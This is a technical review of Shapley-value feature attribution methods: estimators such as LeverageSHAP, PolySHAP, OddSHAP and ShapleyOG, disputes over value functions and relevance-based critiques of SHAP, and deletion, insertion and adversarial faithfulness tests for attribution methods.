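Across eight datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software. On the crime data, with ten evaluations per feature, the average squared error divided by the squared size of the scores was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. The optimised version therefore achieved most of the improvement without LeverageSHAP's new sampling probabilities, probably mainly because it draws coalitions in complementary pairs. When Musco and Witter tested LeverageSHAP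 with and without pairs, pairing cut its error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

### Why complementary pairs help

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition S together with its complement Sᶜ, which contains all the features that S leaves out. Researchers used this trick for years without a general explanation of its success. The 2026 paper on odd estimators, presented at the ICML conference, explains it by splitting the value function v into two parts:

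odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2

even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

The two parts add up to v. Replacing a coalition with its complement flips the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, for the following reasons:

1. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so it is enough to show that the even part's Shapley values are all zero.
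2. Take any order of the features, and suppose that feature i joins when the coalition S is already in place. The even part changes by even(S ∪ {i}) − even(S).
3. Now reverse the order. Feature i joins after all the features that previously came later. Those features form the complement of S ∪ {i}, and adding i turns them into the complement of S.
4. Complements have the same even part, so this time the change is even(S) − even(S ∪ {i}), the exact opposite of the change in step 2.
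5. Every order has a reverse, so the changes cancel in the average over all orders.

The small model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂ confirms this:

| Coalition | Output | Output for the complement | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the odd part, x₁ adds 2.5 whether it comes first (from −3 to −0.5) or second (from 0.5 to 3), and x₂ adds 3.5 either way. In the even part, each feature adds −1.5 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, which averages to zero, so the model's Shapley values are 2.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂.

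The odd part also equals −3 + 2.5·x₁ + 3.5·x₂ on all four coalitions, so it is exactly additive even though the model is not.

Pairing each coalition with its complement lets a regression take advantage of this. The two have equal weights, and their squared errors add up to twice the squared error in the odd part plus twice the squared error in the even part. No term mixes the two parts, so the regression fits each separately. Without pairs, whatever the regression can't fit in the even part adds noise to the scores.

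Mayer and Wüthrich had already proved that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. For permutation sampling, a single order and its reverse are enough. The later of two interacting features gets the whole interaction, and reversing the order gives it to the other, so each gets half on average. This fails for an interaction among three features, because the middle feature gets nothing in either order, while its Shapley value includes a third of the interaction.

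### Fitting the interactions that remain

PolySHAP adds interactions to KernelSHAP's regression. Each interaction has a coefficient α that counts only when all the features in a set T are present. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each coefficient equally among the features involved:

φᵢ = αᵢ + Σ α_T / |T|

The sum runs over the fitted interactions that include feature i, and |T| is the number of features in T. In the small model, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3, so the scores are 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 and 2 + 3/2 = 3.5.

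When the regression uses all the coalitions, this formula gives the exact Shapley values whichever interactions the user includes. This is because Shapley values are the coefficients of a best additive fit, and fitting a richer function first and then an additive function to it gives the same coefficients as fitting the additive function directly. With a limited sample of coalitions, the richer function reduces error in the scores because it leaves less variation unexplained.

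The PolySHAP paper also proved that, with paired samples, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as PolySHAP with every two-feature interaction, provided there are enough samples to determine both fits. For 60 features, PolySHAP would fit 1,770 extra coefficients and get the same result. This is because, once the single features are in the regression, two-feature interactions add flexibility only to the even part, and the scores depend only on the odd part. In the paper's experiments, adding four-feature interactions to a fit that already had three-feature ones made no difference either. The paper conjectured that the same holds for every odd order and the even order after it, and the paper on odd estimators proved it.

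PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only when it includes interactions among three or more features. With all three-feature interactions, it was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. Each interaction adds a coefficient to the regression, which needs more samples than coefficients, and 60 features have 34,220 three-feature interactions. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP could therefore include only a small fraction of these interactions, and the gains were modest.

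RegressionMSR, by Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, uses decision trees to capture interactions. It relies on the fact that, for any approximation g of the value function,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

Here g is a set of boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The method fits the trees to the sampled outputs and computes their Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the second term from the residuals, the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, using an estimator that reuses every sample for every feature. This estimator has little noise when the residuals are small. It would be noisy if applied directly to the model's outputs, because its variance depends on their size and not on the usually smaller differences between neighbouring coalitions.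 Correcting with the residuals also makes the estimate exact when the sample includes every coalition, even if the trees fit badly.

Trees fit their training points too closely, so residuals at those points would understate the trees' errors. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the samples into ten parts, train on nine and calculate the correction on the tenth. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

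With 40 evaluations per feature, RegressionMSR's average error was 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. The comparison with LeverageSHAP varied widely between datasets. RegressionMSR's error was about 279 times lower on data from a health survey, but about 1.5 times higher on property price data. With very few evaluations, the trees fit poorly and RegressionMSR does worse than KernelSHAP.

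### OddSHAP and its benchmark

OddSHAP, introduced in the paper on odd estimators, fits selected interactions to the odd part alone. PolySHAP's interaction terms are neither odd nor even, so OddSHAP uses Fourier terms instead. The Fourier term for a set T is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of T's features and −1 if odd. Replacing the coalition with its complement flips the term's sign only when T has an odd number of features, so OddSHAP can leave out all the even-sized sets.

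OddSHAP evaluates coalitions in pairs and fits boosted trees to the outputs. ProxySPEX, a search method, then finds the largest odd-sized Fourier terms in the trees. OddSHAP fits these terms, along with one for each feature, to the odd part of the sampled outputs. Each coefficient β contributes −2β / |T| to the score of every feature in T. In the small model, the coefficients are −1.25 for x₁ and −1.75 for x₂, so the scores are again 2.5 and 3.5. By default, OddSHAP fits at most one coefficient for every ten evaluations. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

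Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight "games", each combining a model with a value function, and explained 30 predictions in each. DistilBERT is a language model that classifies film reviews, and ViT16 is an image classifier whose input they divided into 16 squares. The other six games use tree ensembles trained on house prices (Estate), breast cancer data (Cancer), two synthetic datasets (IL60 and CG60), a health survey (NHANES) and the crime data (Crime). The table gives the mean squared error at about 100 evaluations per feature. Errors are comparable only within a row, because the models' outputs have different scales.

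| Game | Features | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Estate | 15 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ViT16 | 16 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Cancer | 30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IL60 | 60 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CG60 | 60 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
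| NHANES | 79 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime | 101 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by RegressionMSR with 2.62. OddSHAP ranked first on the four games with the most features and second on the other four. Among those other four, RegressionMSR ranked first on DistilBERT and ViT16, PolySHAP with three-feature interactions on Estate, and FFD-RD on Cancer. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. That assumption suited the tree ensembles but not the neural networks. On DistilBERT, FFD-RD's error was about 35 times OddSHAP's.

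The results are less conclusive for neural networks than the average rank suggests. OddSHAP and RegressionMSR both fit trees, which probably helps them when the model they explain also consists of trees. Tree ensembles don't need estimation, because TreeSHAP computes their Shapley values exactly. The benchmark includes them because those exact values can be used to check the estimates, whereas nobody can enumerate the coalitions of 60 features to do the same for a neural network. The two neural networks in the benchmark had at most 16 features, so it's unclear how well OddSHAP would do on a network with 100 features.

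On DistilBERT, the differences between the best methods are also small in practice. The root mean squared error, in units of the classifier's output, is about 0.009 for LeverageSHAP, 0.007 for OddSHAP and 0.006 for RegressionMSR, compared with 0.025 for permutation sampling. A reader of the explanation would probably notice the improvement over permutation sampling more than any difference among the other three.

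Interactions help more when the budget is larger. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 coefficients, OddSHAP had at most a sixth of LeverageSHAP's error on every game, and 1/62 of it on Cancer. With many more coefficients, OddSHAP overfit. By default, the number of coefficients grows with the budget, so the regression's running time grows with the cube of the budget. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for large budgets.

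### Choosing coalitions as the results come in

The sampling rules described so far are fixed in advance and treat all coalitions of the same size alike. If only a few features interact, many of the sampled coalitions provide little information. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new coalition using the results from earlier ones.

ShaplEIG fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every coalition's output with an uncertainty. The Gaussian process assumes that coalitions that differ in few features have similar outputs, and it learns how much a difference in each feature matters. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of these outputs, it also gives their uncertainty. ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition that should reduce this uncertainty most, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

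On 15 problems with up to 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was the most accurate method overall, and other methods overtook it only briefly and by a small margin. Rundel and colleagues also ran the same Gaussian process with other ways of choosing coalitions, to check that it was not the only source of the improvement. ShaplEIG did better than random sampling and leverage sampling. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain output often did worse than random sampling, presumably because an uncertain output may have little effect on the Shapley values.

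Nine of the 15 problems measured the importance of features, training data or training settings by retraining a model for each coalition, and were not local explanations. Retraining is so slow that the time ShaplEIG spends choosing coalitions may hardly matter. That time matters a great deal for an ordinary explanation, because a run of 2,048 evaluations could take ShaplEIG up to 23 hours.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) later reduced this overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634, depending on the game. It applies the Gaussian process to the odd part and evaluates coalitions in pairs, which halves the number of data points to process. It relearns how much each feature matters only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. On the crime data, the overhead for 2,048 evaluations fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across the games, the error was between 0.53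 and 1.48 times ShaplEIG's, with a geometric mean of 1.03.

These results suggest that frequent updates are unnecessary. ShapleyOG's uncertainty calculation depends on which coalitions it has evaluated, but not directly on their outputs. The outputs affect later choices only when ShapleyOG relearns the importance of the features. Between 1,024 and 2,048 evaluations, it does this only once, at the start of that range.

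The benefit of adaptive selection depends mainly on how long each evaluation takes. For 2,048 evaluations of a model with about 100 features, ShapleyOG adds about a minute of overhead. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, the evaluations take about 20 seconds, and OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds, they take nearly three and a half minutes, and ShapleyOG had a lower average error than every comparison method for the same total time. The overhead grows faster than the number of evaluations, reaching about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger games.

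A network that processes coalitions in large batches may need far less than 0.1 seconds per coalition, so OddSHAP is probably the better choice for many everyday explanations. ShapleyOG makes more sense for models that are slow or charge per query, because it can match OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

ShapleyOG's average rank across 14 games was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. The games on which it did not rank first all had 20 features or fewer. On a dataset of forest fires with 13 features, its average rank was between 3.1 and 3.4, and Rundel and colleagues don't know what property of such games causes it to rank lower. With 13 features there are only 8,192 coalitions, so a user who has the compute to evaluate them all does not need an estimator.

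## Changing what SHAP means by a missing feature

Several fixes keep the Shapley formula but change the value function, which defines the model's output when some features are missing. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the missing features, and some doubt that Shapley values should be based on an average output.

### Three ways to fill in missing features

Let S be the features left in place, T the missing ones, r a reference input and X a random row of the data. Sarpong and Commey list three common value functions:

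- Fixed reference input: v(S) = f(x_S, r_T)
- Marginal average: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_T) ]
- Conditional average: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_T) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal average fills in missing features with values from random rows, regardless of the values of the other features, while the conditional average uses only rows that match those values.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 in half of the rows and agree in 80% of them. The model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at the input (1, 1). When x₂ is missing, the marginal average sets it to 1 half of the time, which gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The conditional average uses only rows where x₁ is 1, and x₂ is 1 in 80% of those, which gives 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. The table compares the SHAP scores for f with those for the model 6·x₁, which has the same output at (1, 1) but does not use x₂.

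| Value function | x₁ and x₂ in the small model | x₁ and x₂ in 6·x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference input (0, 0) | 2.5 and 3.5 | 6 and 0 |
| Marginal average | 1.4 and 1.9 | 3 and 0 |
| Conditional average | 1.55 and 1.75 | 2.1 and 0.9 |

The scores from the two averages are smaller because they divide up the difference between 6 and the model's average output, rather than between 6 and 0. The choice of value function changes only the sizes of the scores for the small model, but for 6·x₁ it determines whether a feature the model ignores gets a score.

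### True to the model or true to the data

Supporters of the marginal average want attributions to be true to the model. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs the postcode to score zero if the model doesn't use it. For the model 6·x₁, the conditional average gives x₂ a score of 0.9 only because x₂ carries information about x₁. The conditional average can also understate how much a model depends on a feature. If x₁ and x₂ always agreed, it would give each a score of 1.5, while the marginal average would give x₁ 3 and x₂ 0. Under the conditional average, a model based entirely on a protected characteristic would therefore seem to depend just as much on a harmless feature that always matched it.

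Supporters of the conditional average want attributions to be true to the data. When x₁ and x₂ always agree, the small model and 6·x₁ give identical outputs on real data, and both get conditional scores of 1.5 and 1.5. Their marginal scores differ, at 1.25 and 1.75 for the small model and 3 and 0 for 6·x₁. Someone could therefore disguise a model by changing its outputs for combinations that never occur, which would alter its marginal scores without affecting any real prediction. Conditional scores also suit a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, whether or not a particular model uses them.

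The conditional average is harder to compute, though. With many features, few or no rows match all the fixed values, so the user has to fit a model of the data, and errors in that model affect the scores.

For an audit of one deployed model, the marginal average seems the better choice because it never gives a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Its scores are less trustworthy when features are strongly correlated. Neither average predicts what would happen if an applicant's income actually rose, since other entries on the application might change too. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions describe causes only under certain assumptions about how the data arise, and users rarely state those assumptions.

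TreeSHAP has two variants, each roughly corresponding to one side. The interventional variant fills missing features from a set of background rows and computes the marginal average over those rows exactly. Its running time grows with the number of rows. The path-dependent variant needs no background rows. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

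The path-dependent variant only approximates the conditional average, and the result depends on how the tree is built. A tree for 6·x₁ that splits only on x₁ gives scores of 3 and 0, which match those from the marginal average. A tree that splits on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches computes the same function, but its scores are 2.1 and 0.9, which match those from the conditional average. Redundant splits like this can occur in a random forest, where each split considers only some of the features. The path-dependent variant is convenient, but its scores are not reliably true to either the model or the data.

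### How an irrelevant feature can get the highest score

Another objection applies to both the marginal and conditional averages, because its examples assume independent features, for which the two averages are the same. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) first raised it, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, extended it to any number of features.

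The objection depends on a definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is minimal if dropping any one of its features would remove the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Equivalently, it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that can change the prediction when given different values.

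One of their classifiers has four binary features. We can think of the first three as sensors and the fourth as a power switch. The output is 1 if the power is on and exactly two sensors are on, so it is 0 when all four features are on. For this prediction, the three sensors form the only minimal sufficient set, because with all of them on, the output is 0 whether or not the power is on. The power switch is therefore irrelevant to the prediction.

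To calculate the switch's SHAP score, suppose that every combination of values is equally likely:

| Sensors already in place | Average output without the switch | Average output with the switch on | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 6/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the switch is equally likely to join after zero, one, two or three sensors, so its score is the average rise over those four cases, 11/64 or about 0.17. Each sensor gets about −0.12, so the switch has the largest score in absolute value even though it is the only irrelevant feature.

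A relevant feature can also score exactly zero. In another of their classifiers, the output is x₁ if x₃ is 0, and x₂ if x₃ is 1. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so x₃ is relevant. But its score is zero because adding x₃ raises the average output by ¼ when only x₂ has already been added, lowers it by ¼ when only x₁ has, and otherwise has no effect, so the changes cancel.

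Both failures can occur together in a model with two features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example in which the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is −5 or 3, depending on x₂. At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, but x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ gets a score of 1. The paper also constructs smooth functions with the same problem, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

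Using a fixed reference input doesn't avoid the problem either. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is 1, and 2·x₂ otherwise. With (0, 0) as the reference, the scores at (1, 1) are again 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

These examples prove that the problem exists, but not that it is common. For the case where an irrelevant feature has the highest score, the proof constructs only one function for each number of features. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore measured how often an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happened for 19.7% of inputs to a published decision tree for diagnosing a disease and about 17% of inputs to a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For five decision diagrams, which resemble trees with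 merged branches, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

The percentages for the two trees cover every possible combination of feature values, so the rates for real patients or fruit may differ. They also count mismatches of any size, including some that are unlikely to mislead anyone. For one input to the disease tree, the relevant feature with the lowest score got 0 and an irrelevant one got 0.0004.

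### Scoring coalitions by whether they guarantee the prediction

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributes these failures to the value function and not to Shapley values themselves. Its main repair is to replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now gets credit in each order where its arrival makes the coalition sufficient. The Shapley–Shubik index measures voters' power in the same way, by counting how often each voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the sensor example, the last sensor to arrive always makes the coalition sufficient, so each sensor scores ⅓ and the power switch scores 0. In the example where x₃ selects a feature to copy, the scores are ⅙ for x₁, ⅔ for x₂ and ⅙ for x₃.

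Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's repaired score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The repaired scores also stay the same when the classes are renumbered, whereas ordinary SHAP scores can change if the model outputs a class number rather than a probability.

For a model with numerical outputs, the user has to choose a tolerance, which is how much the output may change before it counts as a different prediction. Changing the tolerance can change the scores abruptly. Suppose the features of the small model can only be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), a tolerance below 4 gives each feature ½. From 4 up to 5, x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0, because x₂ alone then keeps the output close enough to 6. From 5 up to 6, both features get ½ again.

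The repaired scores are also hard to compute. To establish that a coalition is sufficient, an algorithm must show that no combination of values for the missing features would change the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the scores is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case.

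They therefore also tried a value function that takes less computation: the probability that the prediction stays the same. Using it requires only a small change to the SHAP software. They tested it on six small decision trees with 16 or 24 possible inputs each. The original software gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, while the modified version never did.

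That result is less impressive than it looks because the trees came from the critics' own earlier counterexamples, in which the numerical values of other classes distort the average. The modification removes this distortion, but it can't help when the only outputs are 0 and 1. In the sensor example, the probability of keeping the prediction is one minus the average output, so every score changes sign and the power switch still has the largest score in magnitude. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that the value function that needs less computation lacks the guarantee.

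Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, returned to the full repair and made it faster by checking a sample of inputs. Their tool, nuSHAP, treats a coalition as sufficient if every sampled input that matches it gets the same prediction. It then estimates the scores by permutation sampling. For a fair comparison, they used the inputs that SHAP had sampled. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP.

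They compared the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top few features and equals 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris, a dataset with four features, but only 0.37 on adult, which has 14, and 0.0 on MNIST. Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But the overlap shows only that the two definitions of importance lead to different rankings, which counts against SHAP only if relevance is the right standard.

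The comparison also doesn't establish that nuSHAP describes the models correctly. The MNIST experiment used only about 2,900 sampled inputs for images of 784 pixels each. Fixing a few pixels might exclude every sampled image with a different prediction, even though the network would predict differently for many unsampled images with those pixel values. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are accurate for the sample and may not fully reflect the model. Likewise, the guarantee that irrelevant features score zero applies to the sample and may not hold for the model.

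### Whether relevance is the right standard

In defence of SHAP, the power switch's positive score of 0.17 correctly indicates that having the power on makes an output of 1 more likely on average. It does not explain why the classifier output 0, so a reader who takes the largest score to be the main reason for the prediction is misled.

In a more realistic example, the disease tree predicted that one patient had the disease. Being over five and living in a rural area guaranteed that prediction, as did being over five and not vomiting. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant, yet it had a SHAP score of −0.14, larger in magnitude than the 0.04 for living in a rural area. A doctor might well want to know that the absence of spots counted against the diagnosis, even though it could not have changed the prediction.

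Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature is never needed, either to keep a prediction or to change it. A rejected loan applicant could waste effort changing an irrelevant feature because it had the highest SHAP score. Their objection is convincing against anyone who uses SHAP scores to choose which features to change, but less so against someone who wants to know how each feature shifts the output on average.

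Relevance is also a poor basis for a graded score, because a single rare exception can make a set insufficient. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income is above a threshold, which half of them meet, and whose branch code is not the one blocked code out of 1,000. For an approved applicant, neither fact alone guarantees approval, so the repaired scores are ½ each. If all codes are equally likely and independent of income, SHAP gives income about 0.5 and the branch code about 0.0008, which better reflects how much each usually matters. The problem may be worse for image classifiers. If changing a small group of pixels anywhere in an image can flip the prediction, only sets containing nearly every pixel are sufficient, and the repaired scores become almost uniform.

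*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* answers several objections to the earlier papers. It defends the definition of relevance by pointing to its long history in logic, and shows that counting only the smallest sufficient sets would not make any irrelevant feature relevant. These are good reasons to take the definition seriously, but they do not show that a feature's degree of importance should depend on it.

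In a later paper, two of the original critics and Létoffé agreed that the all-or-nothing test is too coarse. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, note that two insufficient sets both count as failures even if one of them rules out many more ways to flip the prediction. Their new method, AxFi, gives partial credit. It finds every minimal set of features that could flip the prediction, and scores feature j as

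φⱼ = (1/n) · Σ w_Y / |Y|

The sum runs over the minimal sets Y that contain j, |Y| is the number of features in Y, and n is the total number of minimal sets. The weight w_Y can be the share of possible values for the features in Y that flip the prediction. In the loan example, income and branch code each form a minimal set, with weights of ½ and 1/1,000. AxFi scores income 0.25 and branch code 0.0005. This restores most of the difference that the earlier repair removed, and irrelevant features still score zero.

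AxFi took less than 0.01 seconds on average for single decision trees. For a boosted-tree model of vehicle data, it took 493 seconds, compared with 0.001 seconds for SHAP, even though Huang and colleagues estimated the weights by sampling. The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, which makes the method impractical for many large models.

On data about reoffending, AxFi and SHAP often ranked different features at the top. But for one person whom Huang and colleagues examined in detail, the two methods had the same top four features: age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property. AxFi also often disagreed with WFFA, an older score based on how often a feature appears in minimal sufficient sets. AxFi and WFFA both give irrelevant features a score of zero, but that guarantee does not determine how to rank the relevant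 ones.

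## Deletion and insertion tests, and methods trained to pass them

The deletion test replaces features with their reference values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and the insertion test restores them in the same order. With d features, the areas under the two curves are

Deletion = (1/d) · Σ f(input with the top i features replaced)

Insertion = (1/d) · Σ f(reference input with the top i features restored)

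where i runs from 1 to d. For the small model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with a reference input of (0, 0), ranking x₂ first gives deletion outputs of 1 and 0 and an area of 0.5. Ranking x₁ first gives 2 and 0, an area of 1. A smaller deletion area is better, so x₂ should come first.

A small area can reflect lost information or an out-of-distribution input, and the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, as in the earlier comparison with the model 6·x₁, deleting x₂ loses no information, because x₁ has the same value. But the deletion lowers the output of f from 6 to 1. The output of 6·x₁ stays at 6, so x₁ should rank first for 6·x₁.

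### How the fill changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how far the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images. They then compared deletion with insertion on 14,000 explanations and 11 fills:

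- a single colour: zeros, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, or the image's own mean colour
- uniform or normal noise
- the removed pixels themselves, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- a version of the image with the strengths or the positions (phases) of its spatial frequencies scrambled

The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a fill that suited it. The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet50. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable and the insertion ranking was also slightly unstable. Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a steadier measure, but Picard and colleagues tested this difference with 12 methods and 10 fills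 and found that it also depended on the fill.

The correct order of features can depend on the fill value even in a linear model, so this part of the problem doesn't come from strange inputs. For the model 3·x₁ + x₂ at the input (2, 5), replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 6 and replacing x₂ with 0 lowers it by 5, so x₁ should come first. If the fill is 1, the drops are 3 and 4, so x₂ should come first.

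Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this. When zeros replace the features of a linear model, the best order ranks features by weight times value. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which blanks out one part at a time) and RISE (which averages random masks, weighted by the output each one gives) all produce that order. They state that the best order follows the weights alone when the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. That would favour the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

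The second result appears to have its sign reversed. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average. In the example, noise adds an average of 1.5 through x₁ and 0.5 through x₂, so starting with x₂ gives the smallest deletion area, but the gradient ranks x₁ first. The broader conclusion still holds because the best order depends on the fill.

To explain why insertion's ranking of methods is steady, they measured how far each altered image was from the nearest in-distribution image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were far out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from a smaller number of steps on more ordinary images. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill, so a method does well if the first pixels it inserts quickly bring the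 image back into distribution. Methods may differ in that ability in much the same way whatever the fill, which would make the ranking steady without making it a good measure of faithfulness.

A good fill should remove information while keeping the image familiar to the network, and none of the 11 standard fills did both well. Fills that removed more information produced images less familiar to the network. Many also weren't neutral. When ResNet50 was given an image made only of fill, it often predicted some class with high confidence. Picard and colleagues therefore made a separate fill for each network by searching for an image that sets the input to the network's last layer to zero, while keeping spatial frequencies at their typical strengths in the dataset. This fill balanced the two properties better than the standard ones. That makes it a more sensible choice, but doesn't establish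 that the ranking it produces is correct.

### Realistic and adversarial fills

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, object to zeros with the example of a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Replacing part of a black cat with black pixels removes nothing, and may even make the classifier more confident. Their test, FUD, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by gradually turning noise into a picture. It keeps the pixels that the attribution ranks highly and repeatedly adjusts the others in the direction

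∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term comes from the diffusion model and makes the image x more realistic. The second comes from the classifier and moves the image away from the predicted class y, so that the generated part doesn't add new evidence for y. FUD omits the second term for roughly the first 5% of the sampling steps, because the classifier's gradients are not very informative while the gap is still mostly noise.

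The second term addresses an objection that Picard and colleagues raise against realistic fills. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. If an evaluator deletes the snow, an ordinary diffusion model will use the rest of the picture to paint it back. If the evaluator deletes the dog, the model may paint still more snow. Picard and colleagues also show two very different deletion masks that produce almost the same reconstruction, and so the same deletion score. In the example where x₁ always equals x₂, a realistic fill would restore whichever feature was missing, and both rankings would tie.

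FUD assumes that the diffusion model has learned the same kind of images as the classifier, and that the second term removes evidence for the class without creating evidence against it. The second assumption is doubtful, because a gradient that lowers the probability of "husky" may add features of another breed, and a larger gap leaves more room for them. Zhu and colleagues report that evaluations of attribution methods with FUD differ significantly from those with earlier tests and are more reliable. Such a large change of fill should produce different results, but it is harder to establish that they are more reliable, because we can't tell from realistic test images which features the classifier used.

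*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) instead replaces features with adversarial values. It first uses projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that ABLE also uses, to make a slightly altered copy of the input that the model misclassifies. It then copies values from the altered input into the original, starting with the highest-ranked features in one run and the lowest-ranked in another. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall faster in the first run. AIM sets the size of the attack so that replacing every feature reduces accuracy to about chance.

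They compared AIM with zeros and with interpolation from neighbouring values on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings of brain activity. The method with the best faithfulness score differed between fills:

| Features | Best with AIM | Best with interpolation | Best with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveform | Absolute gradient | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients |
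| Audio spectrogram | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG electrodes | Squared SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG over time | Squared SmoothGrad | Absolute gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

(Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer by their gradients, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of it.)

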